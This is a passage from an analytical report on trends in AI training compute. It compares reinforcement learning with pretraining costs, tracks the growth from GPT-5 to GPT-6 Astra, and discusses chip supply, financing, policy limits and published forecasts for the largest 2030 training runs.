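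Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every attempt. Generation still takes most of the chip time, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. For example, if generation runs at 5% of peak speed and training at 40%, generation takes 73% of the chip time. Overall utilisation is then about 15%, within the 5–20% that Epoch AI assumes for RL.

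RL also provides little feedback per token. Pretraining checks the model's prediction against the real text at every token, but RL may give only a single pass or fail for a whole attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that models of o1's generation gained less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens on their longest attempts. As developers train on longer tasks, the feedback per token falls further.

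### The growth of RL from 2024 to 2025

Few developers disclose how much RL they use. The table compares RL with the pretraining of the underlying model.

| Model | RL training | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 1e20 FLOP | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 1e23 FLOP | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% of GPU-hours |
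| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | About 5% of cost |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Undisclosed | About 100%, according to xAI's chart |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (May 2025). They are probably too low for leading models, because Microsoft and Nvidia first trained their models on worked examples from other reasoning models. A range of 1–10% is a reasonable guess for leading models in early 2025.

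RL compute grew very quickly from this small base. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a similar jump from Grok 3, with RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

xAI's claim is hard to square with Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for the whole of Grok 4's training. If pretraining took as much compute as Grok 3, 4.6e26 FLOP, and RL took the same again, the total would be about 9e26. The figures fit better if xAI was comparing chip time. At a quarter of the utilisation, an equal amount of chip time would add only about 1.2e26 FLOP, for a total of 5.8e26.

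### Why tenfold increases could not continue

When reinforcement learning (RL) was a small part of training, a developer could increase RL compute tenfold at little extra cost. The table starts with RL compute at 1% of pretraining compute and holds pretraining compute constant.

| RL relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
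| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |

If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, it would go from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in eight months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the developer's total training compute. Epoch AI predicted in May 2025 that RL compute might match pretraining compute within a year and that its growth would then slow to about 4x a year. xAI appears to have reached that point in July, at least in chip time. In November, Ord judged in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it but had not quite reached it.

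Besides compute, RL needs problems that are difficult but have answers a program can check, and developers may struggle to find or create enough of them. Epoch AI suggests the time needed to build new training environments has already kept RL from growing even faster than tenfold every four months.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used about 100 times as much compute for each numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, until GPT-5. That model, released in August 2025, probably took about 5e25 FLOP, which is only 2.5 times as much as GPT-4 and less than GPT-4.5, which had taken more than 1e26 FLOP six months earlier.

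Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. For example, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could match it. These figures are illustrative and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark. The comparison also excludes the cost of experiments, which became more expensive.

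OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. According to Epoch AI, it didn't apply the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time and computing capacity. Scaling up RL takes many experiments, each slower and more expensive on a large model, and OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality problems. It was also under pressure to release a model soon, since Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

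Pretraining still improved models, despite GPT-4.5's poor reception. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released these models within eight months, so they used similar methods. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as this trend predicted, or slightly better. It looked disappointing because people compared it with newer models with better post-training.

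In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, because scaling up RL would soon take much more compute and OpenAI was about to get many more chips. It said a shortage of good pretraining data or RL environments could prove it wrong, and that the return to faster growth might be brief.

### GPT-6 Astra and the return of large pretraining runs

GPT-6 Astra used more compute than GPT-4.5, and the main uncertainty is how much more. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of its GPUs would pass the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, about 6e26 FLOP, in five weeks using 8-bit arithmetic or ten weeks using 16-bit.

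Pretraining compute increased too. 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, reports that Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining. The estimate of 1.6e27 FLOP may therefore cover only pretraining, with RL compute additional to it. If so, Josh You's forecast that no pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027 was too cautious by at least several months.

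Astra is also about the size that OpenAI's old pattern implied for GPT-5. The table uses the same estimate.

| Period | Increase in compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 (29 months) | 2.5x | 1.5x |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (13 months) | 32x | 25–30x |
| GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra (42 months) | 80x | 3.5x |

A forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-5 alone would have expected growth to stall, while one who extrapolated from GPT-5 to Astra would expect impossibly fast growth. Average growth over the whole period is close to the growth in OpenAI's computing capacity. In 2025, You told Transformer that making models 100 times larger every two years was unrealistic because it would require ten times as much capacity each year, but that the same increase every three years might be feasible. OpenAI came close to that slower pace.

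Anthropic's Mythos, at an inferred 1.3e27 FLOP, would be a second large pretraining run in 2026. The two models are good evidence that leading developers still want more pretraining when they have the chips, but weaker evidence about how much it helps. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Astra led Epoch's general capabilities index in September 2026 with 166 points, to 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was still ahead on software engineering, and its training compute is unknown.

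tmychow had argued that the cost of serving models would bring large pretraining back. A reasoning model that writes a very long answer is expensive every time someone uses it, while a larger base model may need fewer steps. Astra fits this argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer use in about 47% less time per task, and 吕 reports that it often needed less written reasoning. But better RL could also have made Astra's reasoning shorter, and OpenAI credits both stages of training.

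### How much more RL helps

Khatri and colleagues ran the most systematic public study of RL scaling. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They set aside 1,000 maths problems from training and regularly measured how often the model solved them. They found that the success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the maximum gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the paper's best method, B was about 2. At that value, the model achieves 90% of the maximum gain when C is three times C_mid and 99% when C is ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in RL compute would add almost nothing for the same model on the same problems.

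The curve was predictable enough to be useful for planning. When the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely matched the next 50,000. The maximum success rate depended on the method. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer answers also raised it but slowed early progress.

A larger base model helped most. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, needed a sixth of the RL compute to outperform the 8-billion-parameter model, and its maximum performance was much higher. This suggests that RL complements pretraining, and that a developer with plenty of RL compute gains from a larger base model. However, even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed, the longest run would have used less than 1e24 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of Astra's compute. The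 study also focused on maths, with one test that added coding.

Ord drew a more pessimistic conclusion from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. On a maths competition, letting o1 think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL training. OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, since 10,000 times as much RL training raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

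Ord combined this ratio with earlier research on the trade-off between training and thinking time. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining, the usual step between GPT generations, would take about a million times as much RL. By November 2025, developers had already increased RL about a millionfold, which at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. Ord concluded that RL might provide another jump or two in reasoning ability, and that later gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking.

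Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that longer thinking is often a more efficient use of compute than more RL, but considered the 10,000-fold figure unreliable. Ord had measured slopes on charts with few data points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from one of the axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as an older method that DeepSeek had used. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

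Epoch AI also argued that RL lets models do some tasks they could not do before, however long they thought. If Ord's ratio held for every task, Grok 4 without its RL training could match the finished model by thinking 100 times as long, which seems unlikely for long tasks that require using software.

A related dispute is whether RL teaches models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment that compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark. If that held at larger scale, the base model would limit what RL could achieve. Nesov presented this as an open question in 2025 because the experiment used little RL. Astra has since helped solve long-standing open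 problems in mathematics, which makes a low limit less plausible. But OpenAI increased both pretraining and RL, so Astra's results don't show how much each contributed.

Ord's estimate seems to conflict with Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5. Epoch AI thought that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining, whereas Ord's ratios imply that it takes about 27 times as much RL to match a tripling of pretraining. The two probably differ partly because Epoch AI counted the benefit of longer answers as a gain from the new training, while Ord attributed most of it to the thinking time. The disagreement matters less than it seems for forecasting the largest run. Developers will want to spend more on RL if it works well, and if its returns are running out, they have more reason to enlarge pretraining again, unless they decide to use the compute for longer answers to users.

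### What this means for a run in 2030

The shift to RL could affect the 2030 forecast in three ways.

- **Smaller runs.** Developers could keep using RL and longer thinking as substitutes for pretraining. If they repeated the tenfold saving behind GPT-5, a pretraining run of 2e29 FLOP would shrink to 2e28.
- **The same chip time, used differently.** If RL took half of the chip time at a quarter of pretraining's utilisation, the chips that could perform 2e29 FLOP in pretraining would perform about 1.25e29 in total.
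- **A delay, then renewed growth.** Developers would use up the cheap gains from RL first and then return to larger pretraining runs, leaving the long-term growth rate about the same.

The AI models released in 2026 are most consistent with a delay in larger training runs. OpenAI returned to large-scale pretraining within about a year of GPT-5, which is evidence against a lasting move to smaller runs. But RL's share of compute could be growing even if larger runs were only delayed, so the reduction to 1.25e29 could still apply. OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided Astra's compute, and RL's share of chip time could be anything from a small fraction to about half.

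RL could also take a larger share of training compute because text is running out. Nesov estimated that a very sparse model trained with 5e28 FLOP would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens, or a 100-trillion-token dataset repeated 14 times. Developers could put some of that compute into RL instead, if they can create enough problems for the model to train on.

### Whether RL removes the need for a giant campus

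RL is easier than pretraining to spread over several sites. In pretraining, the chips must constantly combine their updates to the model, whereas in RL the chips that generate attempts can work separately from those that update the model. The generating chips send back text and scores, which amount to very little data, and periodically receive a new copy of the model. A copy with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 10 terabytes, which a 1-terabit-per-second link could deliver in 80 seconds.

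The copies of the model that generate attempts don't have to be fully up to date. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the model being trained get up to eight updates ahead of the copies. They did not test this across distant sites, but their result suggests that a delay of minutes would be tolerable. A developer could therefore generate attempts at smaller campuses, or on older chips, and run only the updates at its main site.

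Long tasks also limit how quickly a training run can update the model. If an attempt takes eight hours and the model can be at most eight updates ahead of the version that started it, each update has to take at least an hour on average. At that pace, the 7,400 updates in Khatri and colleagues' longest run would take about ten months. Extra sites would allow more attempts per update but would not shorten each attempt.

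RL also comes after pretraining, so spreading RL across many campuses does not reduce the power that pretraining needs. Suppose a developer split a seven-month run of 2e29 FLOP equally between the two stages, with 3.5 months for each. Pretraining would still need about 5 GW of IT power at closely linked sites. RL at a quarter of the utilisation would need 20 GW to do the same amount of computation in the same time. The developer could spread the RL chips across many campuses, but it would need many more chips than for a run of pretraining alone.

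## Whether chips, money and policy will let the growth continue

Training runs can keep growing only if chip makers supply more chips, someone pays for them and governments let developers use them. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first and chip manufacturing second, and it did not study investment in depth. By late 2026 power looked less restrictive. Chips were the main limit in the short term, and money had become the most likely limit on growth through 2030.

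### Chip sales and the installed stock

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026. Google's supply has meanwhile accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

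Epoch AI presents an older figure of 3.3x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x) as growth in the total computing capacity available, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The figure is higher than 2.5x mainly because the trend starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, which suggests that 2023 was the exception.

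The installed stock, meaning all the chips sold so far, can grow faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, with 2.7 times as much added as in 2024. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, they will add about 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, an increase of 2.7x. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will grow about 2.6x in 2027 and then settle at 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's measurement of 2.6x growth in the year to November 2026 fits this pattern. Applying 3.3x a year to the stock from the end of 2025 would overestimate the 2030 stock more than threefold.

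### What limits chip output

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the computing, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on AI chip output that year.

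Packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Memory may now be harder to obtain. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Part of memory's rise could be due to chips using more of it rather than to scarcer supply.

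Logic dies will become a limit later if growth continues. If the computing power sold grows 2.5x a year and chips get 44% faster each year, as the 2024 projection assumed, chip makers would have to produce about 1.7 times as many chips each year as the year before. If each chip needed the same amount of silicon, the AI industry would need as many advanced logic dies in 2029 as the world produced for all purposes in 2025. AI companies can outbid phone makers for some of this capacity, but new leading-edge factories take four to five years. Chip makers have to commit to the factories of 2030 and 2031 before they know how much AI companies will buy.

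### How much compute each company has

The best-supplied developers have grown faster than the chip supply. OpenAI disclosed that its data centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold over those two years. Computing power grew faster than electrical capacity, which rose roughly tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

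Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Converting that spending at rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million calculated from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 calculated from power. OpenAI's growth in 2025 may therefore have been nearer 3x than 4x.

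| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The Google and Meta estimates are uncertain because outsiders have to guess how each company divides its chips between frontier AI and other work, such as choosing advertisements. The Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's size, but Epoch AI found about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the Amazon campus in Indiana alone, which makes a total above a million plausible.

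OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of that year. If OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power would have grown 2.5x a year since 2025. If chips keep improving at their usual pace, its computing power would grow a little over 3x a year, down from about 4x.

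### The ceiling on a company's share

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading companies cannot keep growing faster than the industry for much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even the five developers in the table probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller language models and image generation, so a company with enough money could expand by renting chips that others would have used.

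In his example, the two leaders start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's stock triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year:

after 2.5 years: 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^2.5 ≈ 41%

after 5 years: 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 ≈ 84%

After that, little of the world's stock is left for the leaders to take, and they can grow only about as fast as the industry. The more recent estimate, that the stock grows 2.6x a year, brings this point closer. If the leaders still quadruple each year, they will reach 80% of the stock in a little over three years, or early 2029.

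To keep growing 4x a year at that point, the leaders would need the whole industry to grow 4x a year. Better chips would provide only part of this. Epoch AI estimates that the computation each dollar buys has grown about 30% a year historically and 49% a year since 2023. Capital expenditure would therefore have to grow 2.7x to 3.1x a year. Starting from You's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030, between a sixth and a quarter of the world's current economic output. He concluded that spending could grow this fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

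There are reasons to think that the ceiling could arrive earlier or matter less:

- Google and Meta may refuse to give up chips that they want for their own models. Five cloud and internet companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. If they keep more of it, OpenAI and Anthropic will stop gaining share well before 80%.
- Revenue could support much more spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. You called such growth almost certainly unsustainable, but a few more years of even much slower growth would pay for a lot of chips.
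- The argument applies to a company's fleet, and a single run can grow faster than the fleet. GPT-6 Astra occupied only about 7–14% of OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could train a much larger model without gaining any share of world compute.
- Total compute would keep growing after the leaders reached the ceiling. You expected a slower expansion, with no sudden stop to AI progress.

The ceiling is also more likely to prevent 4–5x annual growth than a run of 2e29 FLOP. Starting from Astra's estimated size, the largest run would have to grow about 3.3x a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. If the world's compute grows 2.5x a year, and runs keep the same length and use the same share of the developer's fleet, the developer would have to triple its share of world compute in four years. For OpenAI, that means going from 10–15% to 30–45%, a range that includes the 33% assumed in the 2024 projection.

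### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, Global Data Center Hub reports. Other companies own nearly all the property and equipment it uses, so its growth depends on their willingness to invest.

The five largest cloud companies are running out of spare cash. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), it did so in the second quarter. Oracle's spending had overtaken its cash flow before June, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

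A company can spend more than this cash flow and still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over many years. All five companies remained profitable. But they now have to draw on savings or raise money from investors, and FactSet (2026) describes a broad turn to borrowing, share sales and leases. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. Investors had not forced a slowdown by mid-2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' average forecast of AI capital expenditure for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

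AI developers can also get lenders to pay for chips directly. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Others lent $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Anthropic's payments are meant to repay both groups of lenders.

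Suppliers reduced the lenders' risk. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the rent on the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it does not support, partly because that debt is repaid last.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for the next year or two, but the arrangement will be harder to repeat on a larger scale. Broadcom and the lenders want to extend it to more than 20 GW by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the chips would require nearly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to support about $600 billion of it to give lenders the same protection. Broadcom probably could not support that much, so lenders would have to accept more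 risk or charge more.

The Information goes further and describes capital as the main bottleneck already. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a projected need for nearly $7 trillion by 2030. Its discussion featured executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, three specialist cloud companies that probably find borrowing harder than Microsoft or Google do. Their difficulties are therefore weaker evidence that the best-supplied developer is short of capital.

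### What would happen if investment fell

Investment could fall if AI revenue is lower than expected, because developers have promised to pay for chips long before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It can draw on its savings for a while, and in November it planned to raise up to $64 billion by listing on the stock market.

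Existing contracts would cost Anthropic about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it spent $5.6 billion on compute and had revenue of $11.6 billion. To keep compute spending at the same share of revenue, it would need about $240 billion of revenue a year, 3.5 times the third-quarter rate. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

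The table shows estimates of how many chips the world would have at the end of 2029 under different levels of spending. The estimates start with 53 million H100-equivalents and spending of $730 billion in 2026, and assume that a dollar buys 49% more computation each year. The last column shows the share of those chips needed for a seven-month run of 2e29 FLOP at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Such a run would take about 13.5 million H100-equivalents.

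| Spending after 2026 | Spending in 2029 | World stock, end of 2029 | Share needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | $3.6 trillion | 890 million | 1.5% |
| Grows 23% a year, like cash flow | $1.4 trillion | 430 million | 3% |
| Stays at the 2026 level | $730 billion | 290 million | 5% |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | $365 billion | 170 million | 8% |

The world would have enough chips for the run in every case, even if spending halved. But Grok 4 and Astra each used only about 1% of the world's AI chips at the time. If spending stayed flat, a developer would have to devote about five times that share to one model when investors had become more cautious. A fall in investment would therefore reduce the likely size of the largest run much more than the physically possible size.

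The estimates depend on chips continuing to get cheaper. If a dollar bought only 30% more computation each year, flat spending would produce a stock of about 230 million instead of 290 million. A lasting memory shortage could have this effect, since memory already accounts for most of the spending on components.

### Policy limits on training

Supply estimates assume that governments will let developers use the chips they buy. Several proposals in 2026 made this less certain. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would give governments the power to block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model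 helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A 90-day wait would have little effect on a forecast for 2030. If the largest run is growing 3.3x a year, the delay would make the record on any given date about a quarter smaller. Companies would also keep installing chips during the wait, so the next run could be larger when it began. The power to block training could have a much larger effect, depending on what a government considered risky. The EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP does not cap the size of a run.

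A court could also limit growth. EconoTimes reports that nonprofits in California are suing five groups of AI developers to stop them developing or deploying more capable systems. If the nonprofits won such an order, the largest American runs could stop growing even if enough chips were available. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so American restrictions alone could affect most of the developers able to attempt a record run.

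Policy is hard to include in a growth rate because a proposed ban would stop growth if it passed and change nothing if it failed. A forecaster can instead estimate how large the largest run would be without new restrictions, then separately estimate the probability of a rule that would keep it much smaller.

### Which limit comes first

Chip supply is likely to be the tightest limit on growth through about 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to buy capacity faster than the industry can add it, and the 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests that customers would have paid for more. The 2024 projection was right that chip production would be harder to expand than power. It still ranked power as the tighter limit because it estimated that one developer would have only slightly more power than a run of 2e29 FLOP would need.

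Since then, developers have found ways to get power faster, especially by installing their own gas turbines. Power could still be the first constraint on a developer that wanted to train on 5 or 6 GW at one campus, but it is less likely to limit a company that can connect several sites.

From about 2028, money looks like the most likely limit on growth. The recent increase in chip sales depends on spending that grows about 70% a year, which the largest buyers can no longer fund from operating cash flow alone. If their spending grew only as fast as their cash flow, the computing power sold would grow about 1.8x a year instead of 2.5x. Weak demand would also make chip and memory makers cautious about building factories, so a shortage of money in 2028 could still limit chip supply in 2030.

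## Forecasts for 2030 made since 2024, compared

By late 2026, forecasters had published at least six estimates of the largest AI cluster or training run of 2030. Most of their central figures are between 7 and 10 GW and between 1e29 and 3e29 FLOP, close to the 2024 projection of 6 GW and 2e29 FLOP. Several forecasters also made predictions for 2025 and 2026, which were fairly accurate or too low for hardware but too high for the size of training runs.

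### The forecasts

The best-known high forecast, from the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, is slightly older than the 2024 projection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years. It would have about 1 million H100-equivalents and draw 1 GW around 2026. By around 2030, it would have 100 million, draw 100 GW and cost more than $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner gave these figures only as orders of magnitude.

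Pilz, Sanders and colleagues extrapolated more systematically in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025). They collected data on 500 machines and fitted trends to the 57 that had ranked in the world's top ten when they started running. Since 2019, the performance of these leading machines had grown 2.5x a year, about equally from more chips and from faster ones. Their hardware cost had grown 1.9x a year and their power 2.0x. If these trends continued from xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, equal to about 20 million H100s. It would need 9 GW and $200 billion of hardware, plus about $90 billion for the buildings. They thought the industry could supply the chips and the money, but that 9 GW would be hard to secure in one place.

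In the same month, Dean (2025) published *Compute Forecast*, which projects AI compute from the supply of chips. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. Dean expected the supply of memory and advanced packaging to let chip output grow 1.65x a year, and chip efficiency to grow 1.35x a year. Together these would increase the world's stock of AI compute about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company would then use 15–20% of the stock and about 10 GW of power. Dean gave no figure for 2030, but expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip output to about 1.25x a year after 2027.

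In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast investment in the largest cluster as part of its work on how many models would pass regulatory thresholds. Its median case for 2030 was a $200 billion cluster. In the low case, AI progress disappoints, developers finish only the clusters they have already begun, and the largest costs $30 billion. In the high case, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. These figures are partly judgement. Epoch AI first used $300 billion for the median case and $2 trillion for the high case, then reduced both because all the training runs together would have needed an unreasonable amount of power. Even then, the high case implied 700 GW for training worldwide, which Epoch AI called plausible but unlikely.

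In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast the power of the largest run. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses this relationship:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

The forecast assumed that compute would grow 4.2x a year, run lengths 10–20% a year and efficiency 33–52% a year. Sampling from the uncertainty in all three gave power growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year, with a central estimate of 2.6x. The largest run's power draw would grow from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030.

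A month later, Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind had commissioned. The report extends several trends separately and projects a training run of about 1e29 FLOP, about 10 GW of power and a cluster costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI considered a continuation of the trends the most likely outcome and a change in investors' mood the largest uncertainty.

*Slowdown After 2028* (2025), one of Nesov's two forecasts, extrapolated the growth in spending on training systems. A 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. At the same pace, a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and Nesov doubted that anyone would pay for it unless AI had become far more capable. Without that spending, growth in training compute would fall to 1.4x a year, the rate at which computation gets cheaper, which implies about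 1e29 FLOP in 2030. A commenter argued for 1.56x, partly because chip makers' profit margins would shrink. That rate would raise the 2030 figure only to about 1.2e29 FLOP.

In 2026 Nesov instead estimated the total power a leading AI company would have and allocated a quarter to a third of it to one run. The table shows the IT power of the company's fleet at the end of the previous year, when the run would start. Feynman is the generation of Nvidia chips after Rubin.

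| Year of model | Company's fleet (GW) | Power for the run (GW) | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3–4 | 1 | Blackwell | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 10 | 3 | Blackwell | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 17 | 5 | Rubin | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 28 | 7 | Rubin | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 40 | 11 | Feynman | 2.2e29 |

Compute grows unevenly because of the chips. Power for the run rises by two-thirds between 2028 and 2029, but compute quadruples because Rubin is so much faster in 8-bit arithmetic. The 2030 run still uses Rubin because Nesov expects the company to need its newest machines to serve users. Nesov estimates that the 2030 model would ideally train on ten times as much unique text and other data as exists, so it would have to be larger than ideal and train on the same data about three times.

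Epoch AI has also estimated that if the US government spent the same share of the economy on AI as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, about $244 billion a year, three years of spending would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2e29 FLOP. That would be about two years ahead of the trend. The estimate is not a prediction that such a programme will happen.

### The forecasts in common units

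The forecasters used different units, so the figures marked with an asterisk in the next table are conversions. Most use the ratios in the 2030 estimate by Pilz and colleagues, which are 2.2 million H100-equivalents per GW and $10,000 of hardware per H100-equivalent. For Nesov's forecasts, the H100-equivalents come from Nesov's own figures for chip speed. The FLOP conversions assume 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. They use the forecaster's expected run length (about six months for Epoch AI's investment cases and 200 days for EPRI), or three months if the forecaster gave none.

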